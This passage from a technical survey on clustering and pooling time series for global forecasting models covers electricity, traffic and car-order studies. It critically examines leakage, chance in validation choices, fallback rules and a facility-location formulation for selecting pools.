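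Ahmadi and colleagues tested both algorithms on hourly electricity demand in 42 areas of Alberta, some dominated by homes and others by oil and gas production. They trained models to forecast one hour ahead using data from 2011 to 2021, tuned them on 2022, retrained them on both periods and tested them on 2023. The models were Ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and two boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and XGBoost. The inputs included past loads, weather, the calendar and energy prices. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of each area's highest load on the study's scale, averaged over the areas.

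| Model | Local | Global | Clustered by coefficients or importances | Clustered rows, unweighted | Clustered rows, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.15 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| XGBoost | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| LightGBM | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.24 | 2.22 |

Each algorithm worked best for the kind of model it was designed for. Clustering by coefficients recovered most of the accuracy Ridge had lost through sharing, but local Ridge models remained the most accurate. Weighted row clusters reduced the error of the global tree models by about 2%. The published figures for Ridge with weighted row clusters may be a copying error, because they are identical to those of the global model, including those for the best and worst areas.

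The evidence for matching the clusters to the model is weaker than the study suggests. LightGBM is described as less accurate when whole series were clustered by importances, but only its squared and percentage errors rose, while its mean absolute error fell slightly. All the gains from clustering are small and come from a single test year, without random groups for comparison. The local and global models' one-hour-ahead forecasts also tended to repeat the latest load, which leaves little room for better clusters to improve accuracy.

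### Clustering the nodes of a power grid

*Extending Load Forecasting*, the electricity demand study mentioned in the first section, tested feature clusters at about 100 nodes belonging to one American utility. These nodes are the points where local networks draw power from the grid. The researchers clustered them by k-means on features such as trend, seasonal strength, entropy and autocorrelation. They used only three clusters because small groups of volatile series might lead to over-fitting.

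They trained on hourly data from 2018 to 2020 and forecast each day from January to September 2021 on the previous afternoon. The model adds up separate effects for trend, season, holidays, recent load and temperature. Even their "global" version estimates trend and seasonality separately for each node and shares only the more flexible parts, so it already allowed for some differences between nodes before any clustering.

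| Model | Sum of all nodes: RMSE | MAE | Individual nodes: RMSE | MAE | Mean squared scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One local model for the total, split among nodes | 18.68 | 13.09 | 7.88 | 7.79 | 4.04 |
| One global model | 18.70 | 12.75 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Three clustered models | 17.72 | 11.92 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Clustering reduced the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the total by 5% and its mean absolute error (MAE) by 7%, with both errors measured in megawatts. But it slightly worsened the forecasts for individual nodes, whose scaled squared error rose by 10%.

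The forecast for the total can improve while those for its parts get worse because, as in M5, the total's accuracy depends on how far the parts' errors cancel out. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* suggests that three separately trained models are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and compares the effect to averaging several models. If this is correct, three random groups might also have improved the total, but the researchers did not test any. They also did not fit a local model to each node, so the results do not show whether sharing a model helped at the node level.

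Clustering helped less when the forecasts were compared with the utility's own measurements of the total, which differ somewhat from the sum of the node readings. It then reduced the RMSE by 3% and the MAE by 4%.

### Why similar series may need different models

Suppose product C sells 4, 3, 2 and 1 units over four weeks, then repeats the cycle, while product D sells 1, 2, 3 and 4 and repeats. Over a long period, both have the same average, variance, seasonal strength and spectral entropy, and the same autocorrelation at every lag. Feature-based clustering would probably put them in the same group. But after a week in which it sells 2 units, C sells 1 and D sells 3.

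A deep enough decision tree with one lag can forecast either product perfectly when trained on that product alone. When trained on both, it averages the two outcomes and forecasts 2 units after a week with 2 sales. It would be wrong by one unit every week for both products.

Series with different features can also follow the same rule. Suppose product E sells 10, 12, 14 and 16 units and product F sells 40, 35, 30 and 25. Their averages and variances differ, and their trends run in opposite directions, so clustering would probably separate them. Yet adding the latest change to the latest value fits both series, and forecasts 18 units for E and 20 for F. Training a separate model for each would halve the data available for learning that rule.

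Whether two series share a rule also depends on the model's inputs. With four lags, C and D could share a model, because each repeats its sales from four weeks earlier. Standard features are computed without reference to the model, so they would be the same however many lags it uses.

Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, also object that similarity need not match the forecasting objective and that grouping by it can cause negative transfer. Their method groups series by forecast error, which the next section covers, but its safeguard would also work with feature clusters. If a cluster's model has a higher average error than the global model in the validation period, the global model forecasts that cluster's series instead. This cannot guarantee an improvement in the test period.

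Clustering by coefficients, as in the Alberta study, comes closer to comparing the rules themselves, but it can still mislead when inputs overlap. Suppose the latest load and its three-hour average are nearly equal. A model with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on them then gives almost the same forecasts as one with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, but k-means treats the two sets of coefficients as far apart. Clustering is also less reliable for short series, because their coefficients are imprecise.

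### Unstable clusters, short histories and changing behaviour

K-means can give different clusters when it starts from different centres. K-means++ spreads out the starting centres, which makes a poor start less likely. On the monthly electricity data, Godahewa and colleagues' recurrent networks had an error of 27.37 with k-means and 25.64 with k-means++, compared with 26.76 for the single network. Clustering on the same features made the forecasts worse with k-means and better with k-means++, although randomness in training the networks may explain part of the difference. Godahewa and colleagues mainly addressed this by averaging forecasts over several clusterings, which also reduces the effect of putting a series in the wrong cluster.

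Short histories make some features impossible to compute and others unreliable. The software that Bandara and colleagues used needed two seasonal cycles, or 24 months, and some CIF2016 series had only 23. They left all 15 series with the six-month horizon out of the clustering and trained a separate network on them. The grid-node study removed nodes with less than a year of training data, but a retailer that has to forecast new products cannot exclude them.

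Even when a feature can be computed for a short series, sampling error can determine which cluster the series is assigned to. With 24 observations and no true autocorrelation, the estimated lag-one autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.2, and the estimates for two such series would differ by more than 0.2 about half the time. Until a series is long enough to cluster reliably, a forecaster can use the global model or a pool based on a known category.

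Features computed over the whole history also mix old behaviour with new. In Alberta, demand fell suddenly in many areas during the pandemic and again during the 2023 wildfires, while rooftop solar panels changed it gradually elsewhere. Ahmadi and colleagues expected global training to help tree models handle such changes by giving them a wider range of past loads to average. Global training reduced the error of both tree models by about 5% in stable areas, but in areas with large changes it reduced the error by only 2% for LightGBM and less than 0.5% for XGBoost.

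One response is to recluster the series regularly, using only recent data. A shorter window reflects current behaviour better but makes the features noisier, so some series will change clusters by chance. Clustering rows instead of series avoids moving a whole series at once. If an area's demand pattern changes, another cluster's model can forecast the affected hours, as long as the inputs reflect the change and similar conditions occurred somewhere in the training data.

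## Grouping series by which model forecasts them best

Products C and D in the previous section had identical features but needed different forecasts. Error-based reassignment avoids this problem by ignoring features. The forecaster trains several models and moves each series to the pool of the model that forecasts it best. On two sets of traffic data, Ma and colleagues used the method to cut squared error by 17% to 25% compared with one global model. Such gains are easy to overstate, because one of several models may forecast a series best by luck.

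### The algorithm

In *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar describe a procedure that works like k-means, with a forecasting model in place of each cluster centre:

1. Divide the series at random into a chosen number of groups.
2. Train one global model on each group.
3. Forecast every series with every model and measure the errors.
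4. Move each series to the group whose model had the lowest error on it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no series changes group.

The aim is to minimise the total error over all series, where each series' error comes from its group's model. Any type of forecasting model will do. Ideally, the errors in step 3 come from a validation period kept out of the training data.

Suppose sales of four products, W, X, Y and Z, each fluctuate around an average. Each model has a single coefficient, the share of this week's deviation from the average that persists into next week. Separate models for the four products would have coefficients of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Sales of all four fluctuate equally in the training data, so a group's coefficient is the average of its members' coefficients. The random start puts W and Y in group 1 and X and Z in group 2, which gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3.

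In the validation period, each product's sales start 10 units above their average. The table shows how far above average they are a week later, with the two models' forecasts and their absolute errors in brackets.

| Product | Starting group | Actual | Model 1 | Model 2 | New group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 8 | 5 (3) | 3 (5) | 1 |
| X | 2 | 6 | 5 (1) | 3 (3) | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 5 (3) | 3 (1) | 2 |
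| Z | 2 | 0 | 5 (5) | 3 (3) | 2 |

X and Y swap groups, which cuts the total error from 12 units to 8. Retraining the models on the new groups gives coefficients of 0.7 and 0.1 and reduces the total error to 4. In the next round, every product is already in the group whose model forecasts it better, so the algorithm stops.

If W and Z started in one group and X and Y in the other, both coefficients would be 0.4. The models would make identical forecasts, so no product would move, and the total error would stay at 12, the same as for a single global model. Exact ties are rare in real data, but poor starting groups can still lead to poor final ones. Forecasters therefore usually run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the best result.

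The algorithm always stops if step 3 uses the training data and the same loss as the fitting, and if series stay in their current group when errors tie. Neither retraining nor moving a series can then raise the total error, and there are only finitely many partitions. Using a separate validation period removes this guarantee, because retraining to lower the training error may raise the validation error. Ma and colleagues therefore also set a maximum number of rounds.

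For linear models, the method is closely related to the clustering by coefficients in the Alberta electricity study. Let b̂ be the coefficient that fits a series best over the period used to measure errors. Any other coefficient b raises the total squared error over that period by

(b − b̂)² × (sum of squared inputs).

If the models have one coefficient, choosing the model with the lowest squared error is thus the same as choosing the one with the nearest coefficient. If they have several, differences between coefficients matter only to the extent that they change the forecasts, so this method avoids the false distinctions that k-means can draw when inputs overlap.

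### The same idea in federated learning

Researchers in federated learning use nearly the same procedure to group clients such as phones. *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (2020) calls it the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm, or IFCA. A central server sends every group's model to the participating clients. Each client computes each model's loss on its own data, picks the model with the lowest loss, and sends back its choice with a small update to that model. The server then combines the updates within each group. Each round therefore improves the existing models slightly, whereas López-Oriona and his co-authors refit theirs.

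According to *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (2024), many later algorithms build on IFCA, in which clients choose a group by the loss on their training data. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) includes variants that add randomness. In one, a client sometimes picks a group at random, sometimes picks the model with the lowest loss, and otherwise stays where it is. Another replaces the lowest-loss choice with a random draw in which a group's chance is inversely proportional to its loss, so a model with a loss of 2 is twice as likely to be picked as one with a loss of 4. Random moves can help the algorithm recover from a bad start. In the four-product example, moving any one product at random would break the tie, and the algorithm would then find the right groups in the next round.

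### Choosing the number of groups

López-Oriona and his co-authors recommend choosing the number of groups that gives the most accurate forecasts, instead of using the elbow method or the silhouette score. In the journal version of *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, they say that this completely solves the problem of choosing the number of groups.

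It does so only if the forecaster measures accuracy on new data. Extra groups cannot raise the lowest achievable in-sample error, so choosing the number of groups by that error would lead to one local model per series.

In simulations, the method recovered the true groups better than the reference techniques and forecast more accurately. It also outperformed them on real data, including series from the M1, M3 and tourism competitions. The advantage over clustering by coefficients makes sense for short series, because a group's model can be fitted to all the series in the group from the start.

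The benchmark results probably overstate how well the method would forecast in practice. López-Oriona and his co-authors chose the number of groups and the number of lags by the error on the test period, but a forecaster would have to make both choices before seeing the test data. Most of their runs also reassigned series by in-sample error. Their own comparison showed that even when the algorithm uses errors from a validation period to choose the groups, the error on that period is then lower than the error on test data.

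### Leakage when forming groups

Leakage occurs when a model is trained or chosen using information that a forecaster would not yet have. Grouping series by forecast error can cause leakage even if every model is trained only on the training period, because the group assignments also carry information from the data used to make them.

In-sample reassignment causes a milder problem, which is worse for small groups. Suppose a group's model has p coefficients and is fitted by least squares to m rows. If the noise variance is σ², the model's squared error is about σ²(1 − p/m) on the series it was fitted to and about σ²(1 + p/m) on other series that follow the same rule. A series therefore appears to suit its current group better than an equally good one, by about 2p/m of the noise variance. With 12 coefficients and 100 series of 100 observations each, the difference is only 0.24%, but with five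 series of 50 observations it is almost 10%. Series may then stay in their random starting groups simply because the models were fitted to them. The problem is likely to be worse for flexible models, such as large boosted trees, which can fit their training rows much more closely.

Using the test period to form the groups is a more serious problem. *Model-based Clustering of Individuals' Ecological Momentary Assessment Time-series Data* (Ntekouli, Spanakis and colleagues, 2023) applied the reassignment loop to mood diaries from 187 students in the Netherlands. The students answered questions about their emotions and circumstances up to eight times a day for four weeks, and the models predicted each student's next answers on 12 variables. The first group's starting model came from one randomly chosen student, and the second group's came from the student whom that model predicted worst. The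 algorithm then trained group models on the first part of each student's diary and reassigned the students by squared error on the last part.

The last part of the data, used to place each student in a group, was also the test set. Ntekouli and colleagues compared these error-based groups with a model for each student, one model for everyone and random groups, and found that the error-based groups forecast best. Random groups were a sensible benchmark, but the comparison was unequal because only the error-based method had used the test answers to place students. The study tried between 2 and 20 groups. With 20, each student's reported error came from whichever of up to 20 models did best on that student's test data. Some of the improvement may be real, but this experiment cannot separate it from luck.

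Ghannami (2025), in *Global Forecasting Model for LED Lumen Degradation*, forecast how quickly 4,831 LED samples would dim. Each test lasted 10,000 hours but produced only 11 data points, so holding back even three for validation would remove more than a quarter of the data. One global LightGBM model had an sMAPE 44.5% lower than the industry's standard method, and clustering reduced the error further. Ghannami's algorithm looks for the groups that give the most accurate models without repeated refitting. He reports that it was much faster and more accurate than the only existing algorithm for this purpose, but IFCA and the mood-diary method are also algorithms of that kind.

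### Separate periods for fitting, grouping and testing

Ma and colleagues designed their method to prevent leakage. They divide each series by time into training, validation and test periods, and use only the training period to fill in missing values and set the scale. The procedure then has seven steps:

1. Train a global model on all the series.
2. Divide the series into starting groups, for example at random.
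3. Train a model for each group on the training period.
4. Reassign each series to the model with the lowest error on its validation period.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups settle or the round limit is reached.
6. For each group, compare its model with the global model on validation data, and use the global model if the group's own is worse.
7. Fix these decisions, retrain all the models on the training and validation periods together, and measure errors once on the test period.

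The last retraining recovers the data held back for validation. Step 6 is the fallback to the global model that the previous section mentioned.

The forecasting model is a small recurrent network. One layer compresses readings from hundreds of traffic sensors into a shorter list of numbers, a recurrent layer models how these change over time, and the network converts its forecast back into sensor readings. All groups share the compression layer, and the rest of the network differs by group. A penalty also keeps each group's parameters close to the global model's, so the groups are less separate than in the 2023 method.

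Ma and colleagues reassign series to groups using the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for small errors but grows linearly for large ones. With their settings, an error of four standard deviations gives a loss of 3.5, compared with 8 under half the squared error. A single accident on the road is therefore less likely to determine a series' group.

To choose the number of groups, they run the method from five starts for each number from two to nine and pick the lowest value of

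validation loss + γ × K ÷ N.

Here K is the number of groups, N is the number of series, and γ is 0.05. The theory section used K for series and N for observations. On their first dataset, which has 180 series, each extra group adds 0.00028 to the score, or about 0.7% of the validation loss, so a group is worth adding only if it lowers the loss by more than that.

### The traffic results

PEMS-BAY contains speeds from 325 road sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area, recorded every five minutes. Ma and colleagues grouped days rather than sensors, treating each complete day as one series with 325 components, which gave 180 series of 288 time points. PEMS-SF contains the share of time that vehicles occupy the lanes at 963 sensors in the same region, recorded every ten minutes. It has 440 days of 144 time points each.

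The table shows how much each method reduces squared error relative to one global network. All three methods use seven groups and the fallback. The feature groups come from k-means on the means and standard deviations of the training data.

| Data | Minutes ahead | Feature groups | Random groups | Error-based groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY | 5 | 10.6% | 8.3% | 18.1% |
| PEMS-BAY | 15 | 11.5% | 9.1% | 19.2% |
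| PEMS-BAY | 30 | 15.0% | 11.1% | 23.8% |
| PEMS-SF | 10 | 7.6% | 0.5% | 16.6% |
| PEMS-SF | 30 | 6.3% | 0.3% | 19.0% |
| PEMS-SF | 60 | 7.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

On PEMS-BAY, random groups achieved nearly half the gain of the error-based ones at each horizon. Similarity between series cannot explain the random groups' gain. Seven networks have more capacity than one, and the single network was deliberately small. If the random groups' networks also started from the global model's parameters, as the error-based ones did, they had extra training. Choosing the best of five random divisions on the validation data may have added a little more. A larger or longer-trained global network would have helped to separate these effects, but the comparisons did not include one.

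The random groups also helped unevenly. At five minutes ahead, they lowered the average error by 8.3% but improved the forecasts for only 36% of days, so large gains on a minority of days must have outweighed the results on the rest. Error-based groups improved the forecasts for 84% of days.

A forecaster would choose the number of groups separately for each method instead of using seven for all of them. Random grouping did best in validation with five groups, which reduced the error by 7.0% to 7.7%, and feature-based grouping did best with nine, which reduced it by 13.1% to 18.5%. Using these numbers shrinks the lead of error-based groups over feature groups to about five percentage points. Means and standard deviations are also weak features for this task because they don't measure how traffic changes from one moment to the next.

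PEMS-SF offers better evidence that the grouping itself helped. Random groups gained almost nothing there, while error-based groups improved forecasts on 89% to 98% of days and, at the longest horizon, did at least as well as on PEMS-BAY. However, the result for random groups comes mostly from the global model, which the fallback used in place of the group models on 86% of days.

Ma and colleagues also predicted the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Error-based groups had the lowest average pinball loss on both datasets, but on PEMS-SF these groups improved the median forecast on only about 60% of days. Random groups improved it on slightly more days but had a clearly worse average loss.

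### What it means to group days

Each series is a single day, so the networks train on the early hours of all 180 or 440 days, later validation hours determine the groups, and the final hours are the test. The results therefore show that a model trained on similar days helps forecast the rest of a day. They do not show which sensors should share a model, and they are weak evidence about which of a retailer's products should.

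The design also gives the models data that a forecaster would not have. For example, the group models had learned from the mornings of both the tenth and the hundredth day before they forecast the tenth evening. Forecasting a new day would be a more realistic test. Ma and colleagues suggest using the new day's first hours to find the best existing model, without retraining, but their experiments cover only days that also contributed to the training.

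Some of the groups may reflect differences known in advance, such as those between weekdays and weekends. The network received only recent sensor readings and no calendar information. Comparing the error-based method with a fixed partition by type of day, or with a global model that takes the day of the week as an input, would show how much the method adds beyond calendar information.

The forecasting problem also changes with the hour. On PEMS-SF, the random groups had a squared error of about 0.87 in the validation period and 0.12 in the test period, on the study's standardised scale. The final retraining may account for some of that drop, but a sevenfold difference suggests that the validation period covered much harder hours. The models that do best in those hours may not do best later in the day. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how representative the validation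 period is.

They also acknowledge that strict groups may be too rigid when patterns overlap, and propose weighting the forecasts of several groups. López-Oriona and Sun (2026) had already grouped series by forecast accuracy while letting each series belong partly to several groups, in *Forecasting time series collections via fuzzy clustering*.

### How chance affects the choice

A strict separation of periods prevents leakage but not lucky choices on the validation data. Suppose ten pool models are equally good for a series. Their measured validation errors still differ, because each model happens to suit some of the validation weeks better than others. Let s be the standard deviation of these differences, and assume that they are normally distributed and independent between models. (A snowstorm that spoils all ten forecasts equally does not affect the choice and does not count towards s.)

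The best model has a lead over the average of more than x standard deviations unless all ten fall short of x. The probability that all ten fall short is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the probability that one normally distributed value does. Averaging over this distribution gives an expected lead of 1.54s. The lead grows slowly with the number of options:

| Equally good models | Expected apparent lead of the best |
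|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 5 | 1.16s |
| 10 | 1.54s |
| 20 | 1.87s |
| 40 | 2.16s |

If s is 5% of the average error, a series that moves to the best of ten models appears to gain 7.7%, although its true gain is zero. The average apparent gain is still 7.7% with 1,000 series, because each series has its own model that looks best by chance. The assignment term in the earlier theoretical bound represents this overestimate.

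Choosing among ten complete partitions that the forecaster wrote down beforehand is much safer, because the noise averages out over all the series before the choice. If the noise is independent across the 1,000 series, its standard deviation falls from 5% to 0.16%, and the best partition appears only 0.24% better than average.

When the models really do differ, some series go to the wrong one by chance. In the earlier example of autoregressions with coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, suppose two pool models have already learned these values. A series goes to the wrong model whenever its own estimated coefficient over the validation period falls on the wrong side of 0.5. With 28 validation observations, this happens to roughly one series in eight. The extra squared error beyond the noise is then about 0.03 on average, compared with 0.0004 for correct pools, 0.056 for a single pool and 0.020 for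 local models fitted to 50 observations. Error-based pools would therefore forecast better than the single pool but worse than the local models, solely because of wrong assignments. With 112 validation observations, only about one series in a hundred would go to the wrong model, and the extra error would fall to about 0.002.

The noise s is inversely proportional to the square root of the validation period's length, so halving it takes four times as many independent observations. A longer validation period also makes the groups depend on older data and leaves less data for the initial training, although the final retraining can use all of it.

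Repeated windows serve a similar purpose and cover more kinds of conditions. If the noise in any two of m windows has a correlation of r, the variance of their average is

s² × [r + (1 − r) ÷ m].

With five windows and a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation falls to 0.6s, and the best of ten equally good models appears 0.92s better than average instead of 1.54s. To get this reduction, the forecaster has to choose a model by its average error over all the windows, because choosing a different model for each window would again favor models that did well by chance.

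Ma and colleagues used one validation period, on which seven groups only narrowly beat three. On PEMS-BAY, the best start with seven groups had a penalised loss of 4.08, multiplied by 100, and the best with three had 4.09. This difference of 0.01 is far smaller than the standard deviation of the unpenalised losses across the five starts with seven groups, which was 0.08. A slightly different validation period could therefore have led them to choose three groups, with noticeably smaller gains on the test period. Either choice would still have beaten the global model, since three groups reduced its squared error by 12.5% to 17.3%.

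The test period can show whether an apparent gain was luck, but only if nobody uses it to choose anything. A forecaster who tries two to nine groups on the test data and reports the best result is choosing from eight options. If all eight were equally good, the winner would appear 1.42 standard deviations better than average. Using the test period only once keeps the estimate unbiased for that period, but one period cannot represent every season or market.

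### What the fallback can prevent

Returning to the global model when a group's model does worse in validation limits the damage from bad groups. Suppose a group's model is truly worse than the global one by d, and the noise in the validation comparison has a standard deviation of s. The forecaster wrongly keeps the group's model with probability Φ(−d ÷ s), which is 16% if d equals s and 2% if d is twice s. The average harm is d times this probability, which is at most about 0.17s, compared with d if the forecaster always kept the group's model.

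The calculation requires validation data that was not used to form the groups. Ma and colleagues' method uses the same period to form the groups and to check them, which biases the comparison in the groups' favour. Even if ten group models and the global model were all equally good, each series would move to a model that appeared about 1.54s better than the global one, and almost every group would pass the check.

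Fallback rates are therefore weak evidence that the groups are good. On PEMS-BAY with seven groups, the fallback affected none of the days in error-based groups, 29% in random groups and 37% in feature groups. Ma and colleagues interpret the zero as a sign that their groups suit separate models, but only the error-based method chose group members for their low validation errors. The lower error in the test period supports their conclusion much better.

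The fallback also cannot protect against differences between the validation and test periods, or between the task used for validation and the task the model is later used for. Ma and colleagues say the rule prevents the grouped models from doing worse than the global model under their protocol. This is guaranteed for the one-step validation loss, but not for test data. When the days in PEMS-SF were split into two random groups, half of them returned to the global model, but the squared error still rose by 0.9% for forecasts 10 minutes ahead and by 20.5% for forecasts 60 minutes ahead.

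Error-based groups could fail in the same way. With three such groups on PEMS-SF, the fallback made no corrections, and the error fell by 8.7% at 10 minutes ahead but rose by 11.7% at 60 minutes. The check compared the models only one step ahead, while each 60-minute forecast took six steps and relied on the network's own predictions after the first. It would be safer to split the validation period in two, form the groups on the first part, and use the second to decide on the fallback at every horizon the forecaster intends to use.

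## Selecting pools from a list with a penalty for complexity

Error-based reassignment starts from arbitrary groups and retrains the models whenever the groups change. Nahrendorf and colleagues start instead from a list of pools that a planner could name, such as cars sold in one market or cars with the same body type. They measure how well each pool's model forecasts each series, then select only the pools that reduce the error by enough to justify the added complexity. On a carmaker's orders, forecasts from the selected pools had an RMSSE 11% lower than forecasts from the company's hierarchy and used fewer than a third as many models. But two other error measures got worse, and the test is too narrow to show that hierarchical pools are inferior in general.

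### The selection problem

Let L_ig be the validation loss of series i when pool g's model forecasts it, and let κ_g be the cost of opening pool g. The variable x_ig is 1 if series i uses pool g and 0 otherwise, and y_g is 1 if pool g is open and 0 if it is closed. Nahrendorf and colleagues choose the values that minimise

Σ L_ig x_ig + λ Σ κ_g y_g

under two conditions:

- for each series, the x_ig of the pools that contain it add up to 1, so the series uses exactly one pool;
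- x_ig ≤ y_g for each series and pool, so no series can use a closed pool.

This programme is called POOL-SEL-BP, and λ sets the weight of its penalty for complexity. At λ = 0, every series goes to the pool where its validation loss is lowest, while a high enough λ rules out every pool with a nonzero penalty. Each series on its own also counts as a candidate pool, so a series that gains nothing from sharing can keep a local model.

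The forecaster computes all the losses before the selection starts. Assigning a series to one pool does not remove its data from the others, so a series can help train several models but be forecast by only one. The method can only select pools that are on the list.

Operations researchers call this the uncapacitated facility location problem. A company decides which warehouses to open and which one will supply each customer. Each warehouse has a fixed opening cost and can supply any number of customers, and the delivery cost depends on the customer and the warehouse. Here the series are the customers, the pools are the warehouses and the validation losses are the delivery costs. *Simpler Analyses of Local Search Algorithms for Facility Location* (2008) describes the problem as having an opening cost for each location instead of a limit on the number of locations. The forecaster therefore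 does not have to set the number of pools in advance, unlike with k-means.

Once the open pools are known, each series uses the one that gives it the lowest loss. Deciding which pools to open is harder. Ten candidates give 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but 100 candidates give about 10^30, which is too many to check. Nahrendorf and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver for problems whose variables must be whole numbers.

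Such solvers usually start by allowing fractions, and how much that step helps depends on how the forecaster writes the second condition. *Reinforcement Learning for Node Selection in Branch-and-Bound* (2023) uses one condition per facility, which caps the number of customers served at a large constant M if the facility is open and at zero if it is closed. With M = 4, two series could use a half-open pool and incur only half its penalty. The condition x_ig ≤ y_g would require the pool to be fully open. Both versions allow the same whole-number solutions, but the stricter one gives the solver a better estimate of the lowest possible objective value.

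For long lists, a simpler option is local search, which opens, closes or swaps pools one at a time until no such change lowers the objective. Once opening another pool no longer lowers it, the total loss exceeds that of the best selection by at most the best selection's opening costs. This is because opening any one pool from the best selection, and moving to it the series that use it there, would reduce the loss by no more than that pool's opening cost. Adding these limits over all pools in the best selection gives the bound.

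### An example with four series

Suppose there are four series, A to D, and three candidate pools, AB, CD and ABCD, each with an opening cost of 0.05. Local models have no opening cost, and every loss is relative to the local model's loss. Each series has a loss of −0.20 in its two-series pool and −0.15 in ABCD. The table shows the objective for three values of λ.

| Open pools | Total loss | Opening cost | λ = 2 | λ = 8 | λ = 16 |
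|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | −0.80 | 0.10λ | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| ABCD | −0.60 | 0.05λ | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| None (local models) | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two small pools have the lowest value when λ is below 4, the large pool when λ is between 4 and 12, and local models when λ is above 12. Using two pools instead of one lowers the loss by 0.20 but adds 0.05λ to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 4. Using AB alone is never best, because it has the same penalty as ABCD and lowers the loss by only 0.40.

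These thresholds depend on the number of series. With eight series and the same losses per series, every total loss would double while the opening costs stayed the same, so the thresholds would rise to 8 and 24. A λ tuned on one set of series therefore has a different effect on a larger set. Under the earlier theoretical bound for fixed pools, more series also justify more pools, but the programme does not penalise using the data to assign each series to a pool.

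The score that Ma and colleagues used to choose their number of groups is a special case of the programme's objective. Multiplied by the number of series, it equals the total validation loss plus 0.05 for each group, which is the objective when λκ is 0.05 for every pool. Nahrendorf and colleagues let the penalty differ between pools.

Raising λ never lowers the validation loss of the selected pools, so a forecaster who looked only at that loss would always pick the smallest value. The forecaster can instead choose λ on a separate period, or set it from the cost of a model and the cost of a forecast error.

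### The carmaker's series and candidate pools

Nahrendorf and colleagues had 12 years of monthly orders for one car brand. Each of the 4,386 series covers one of 501 product types in one of 23 markets. The series average 43 months, for a total of about 190,000 observations. Most are short because a car's life cycle typically lasts five to seven years. None of the series is intermittent, unlike many in the M5 data, but 79% are "erratic", meaning orders arrive regularly in widely varying amounts.

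The models forecast six months ahead. They were trained on Years 1 to 11, with Years 9 to 11 also used for validation, and tested on Year 12. The test year has seven windows starting one month apart, the first covering months 1 to 6 and the last covering months 7 to 12.

The list had ten candidate partitions, based on the hierarchy, on product attributes such as fuel type, on clusters, or on combinations of these. The programme selects a whole partition at a time, although its formula describes individual pools. Using the market model for even one series therefore incurs the complexity penalty for all 23 market models. The researchers measured losses on 12 rolling validation folds and compared them with a "no pooling" option that carries no penalty. That option is a naive forecast, so the reported gains from pooling are not gains over well-fitted local models.

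It is reasonable to give a naive forecast no complexity penalty because it needs no training. Trained local models would need one, and at the rate the study applies to other models, 4,386 of them would have a far larger total penalty than any partition on the list.

### Clustering the markets

One candidate partition came from feature-based clustering of the 23 markets. The researchers computed 783 features of each market's total orders and standardised them, then reduced them to 16 principal components that kept 95% of the variance. They then used k-means to divide the markets into five clusters, choosing that number by the elbow method while trying to avoid many very small clusters.

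The clusters contain 10, 9, 2, 1 and 1 markets. For the two markets that are alone in their clusters, the cluster pool and the market pool contain the same series, so averaging over both partitions counts nearly the same model twice.

The clusters may also be unstable. Once the features are standardised, 23 markets can vary in at most 22 independent directions, however many features there are, so keeping 16 components reduces the dimension only modestly. K-means then placed five centres using 23 points in 16 dimensions, and a few unusual years in one market could change the clusters.

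As a check, Nahrendorf and colleagues clustered the markets by dynamic time warping and trained a LightGBM model on each cluster. Feature-based clusters gave a much lower forecast bias (6,056) than time warping (11,501) or one global model (11,510). However, the comparison used Year 12. If the comparison influenced the choice of clusters, the later test results are not fully independent of that choice.

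### From the selected pools to the forecast

Nahrendorf and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 500 and chose 35, which opened four partitions. The table shows how many series used each one and their validation RMSSE relative to the naive forecast.

| Partition | Series assigned | Total change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body type | 114 | −37.2 | −0.33 |
| Market | 64 | −20.3 | −0.32 |
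| Market cluster | 46 | −18.4 | −0.40 |
| Market maturity | 91 | −17.9 | −0.20 |

The assignments cover only 315 series, or 7% of the total. If all the others had kept the naive forecast, the average improvement over all 4,386 series would have been 0.02. The study's plot for tuning λ has averages between about 0.135 and 0.17, so the pools for all the series were probably selected using only some 550 to 700 of them. Many of the rest may have had no orders in the validation years because the cars had already left the market or had not yet reached it.

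The researchers kept the three partitions with the largest total improvement and dropped market maturity. This is a questionable way to shorten the list because a partition's value depends on how much worse its series would do elsewhere. Suppose 50 series improve by 0.40 each in one partition but would improve by 0.39 each in another that is already open. The first partition adds only 0.5, despite a total improvement of 20. Market and market cluster could be close substitutes, since one is a coarser version of the other. The researchers could have found the best three partitions directly by limiting the programme to three open partitions.

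POOL-SEL-BP assigns each series to one pool, but the tested method does not use these assignments for the final forecast. Like the M5 winner's method, it averages the direct and recursive forecasts from every open partition, which gives six forecasts to average for each series.

The best pools for a single assignment may not be the best ones to average. Suppose three pools' forecasts for a car are off by +8, +9 and −12 units. The programme would choose the first pool and rank the third last. Averaging the first and second gives an error of 8.5, but averaging the first and third gives an error of −2. To choose pools for an average, the forecaster would have to measure the validation loss of each combination. This would be feasible with ten partitions, because there are only 120 ways to choose three.

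Ignoring the individual assignments reduces the risk of making choices that look good only by chance, because the tested method uses the validation data only to choose three partitions for the whole set.

### How the costs steer the selection

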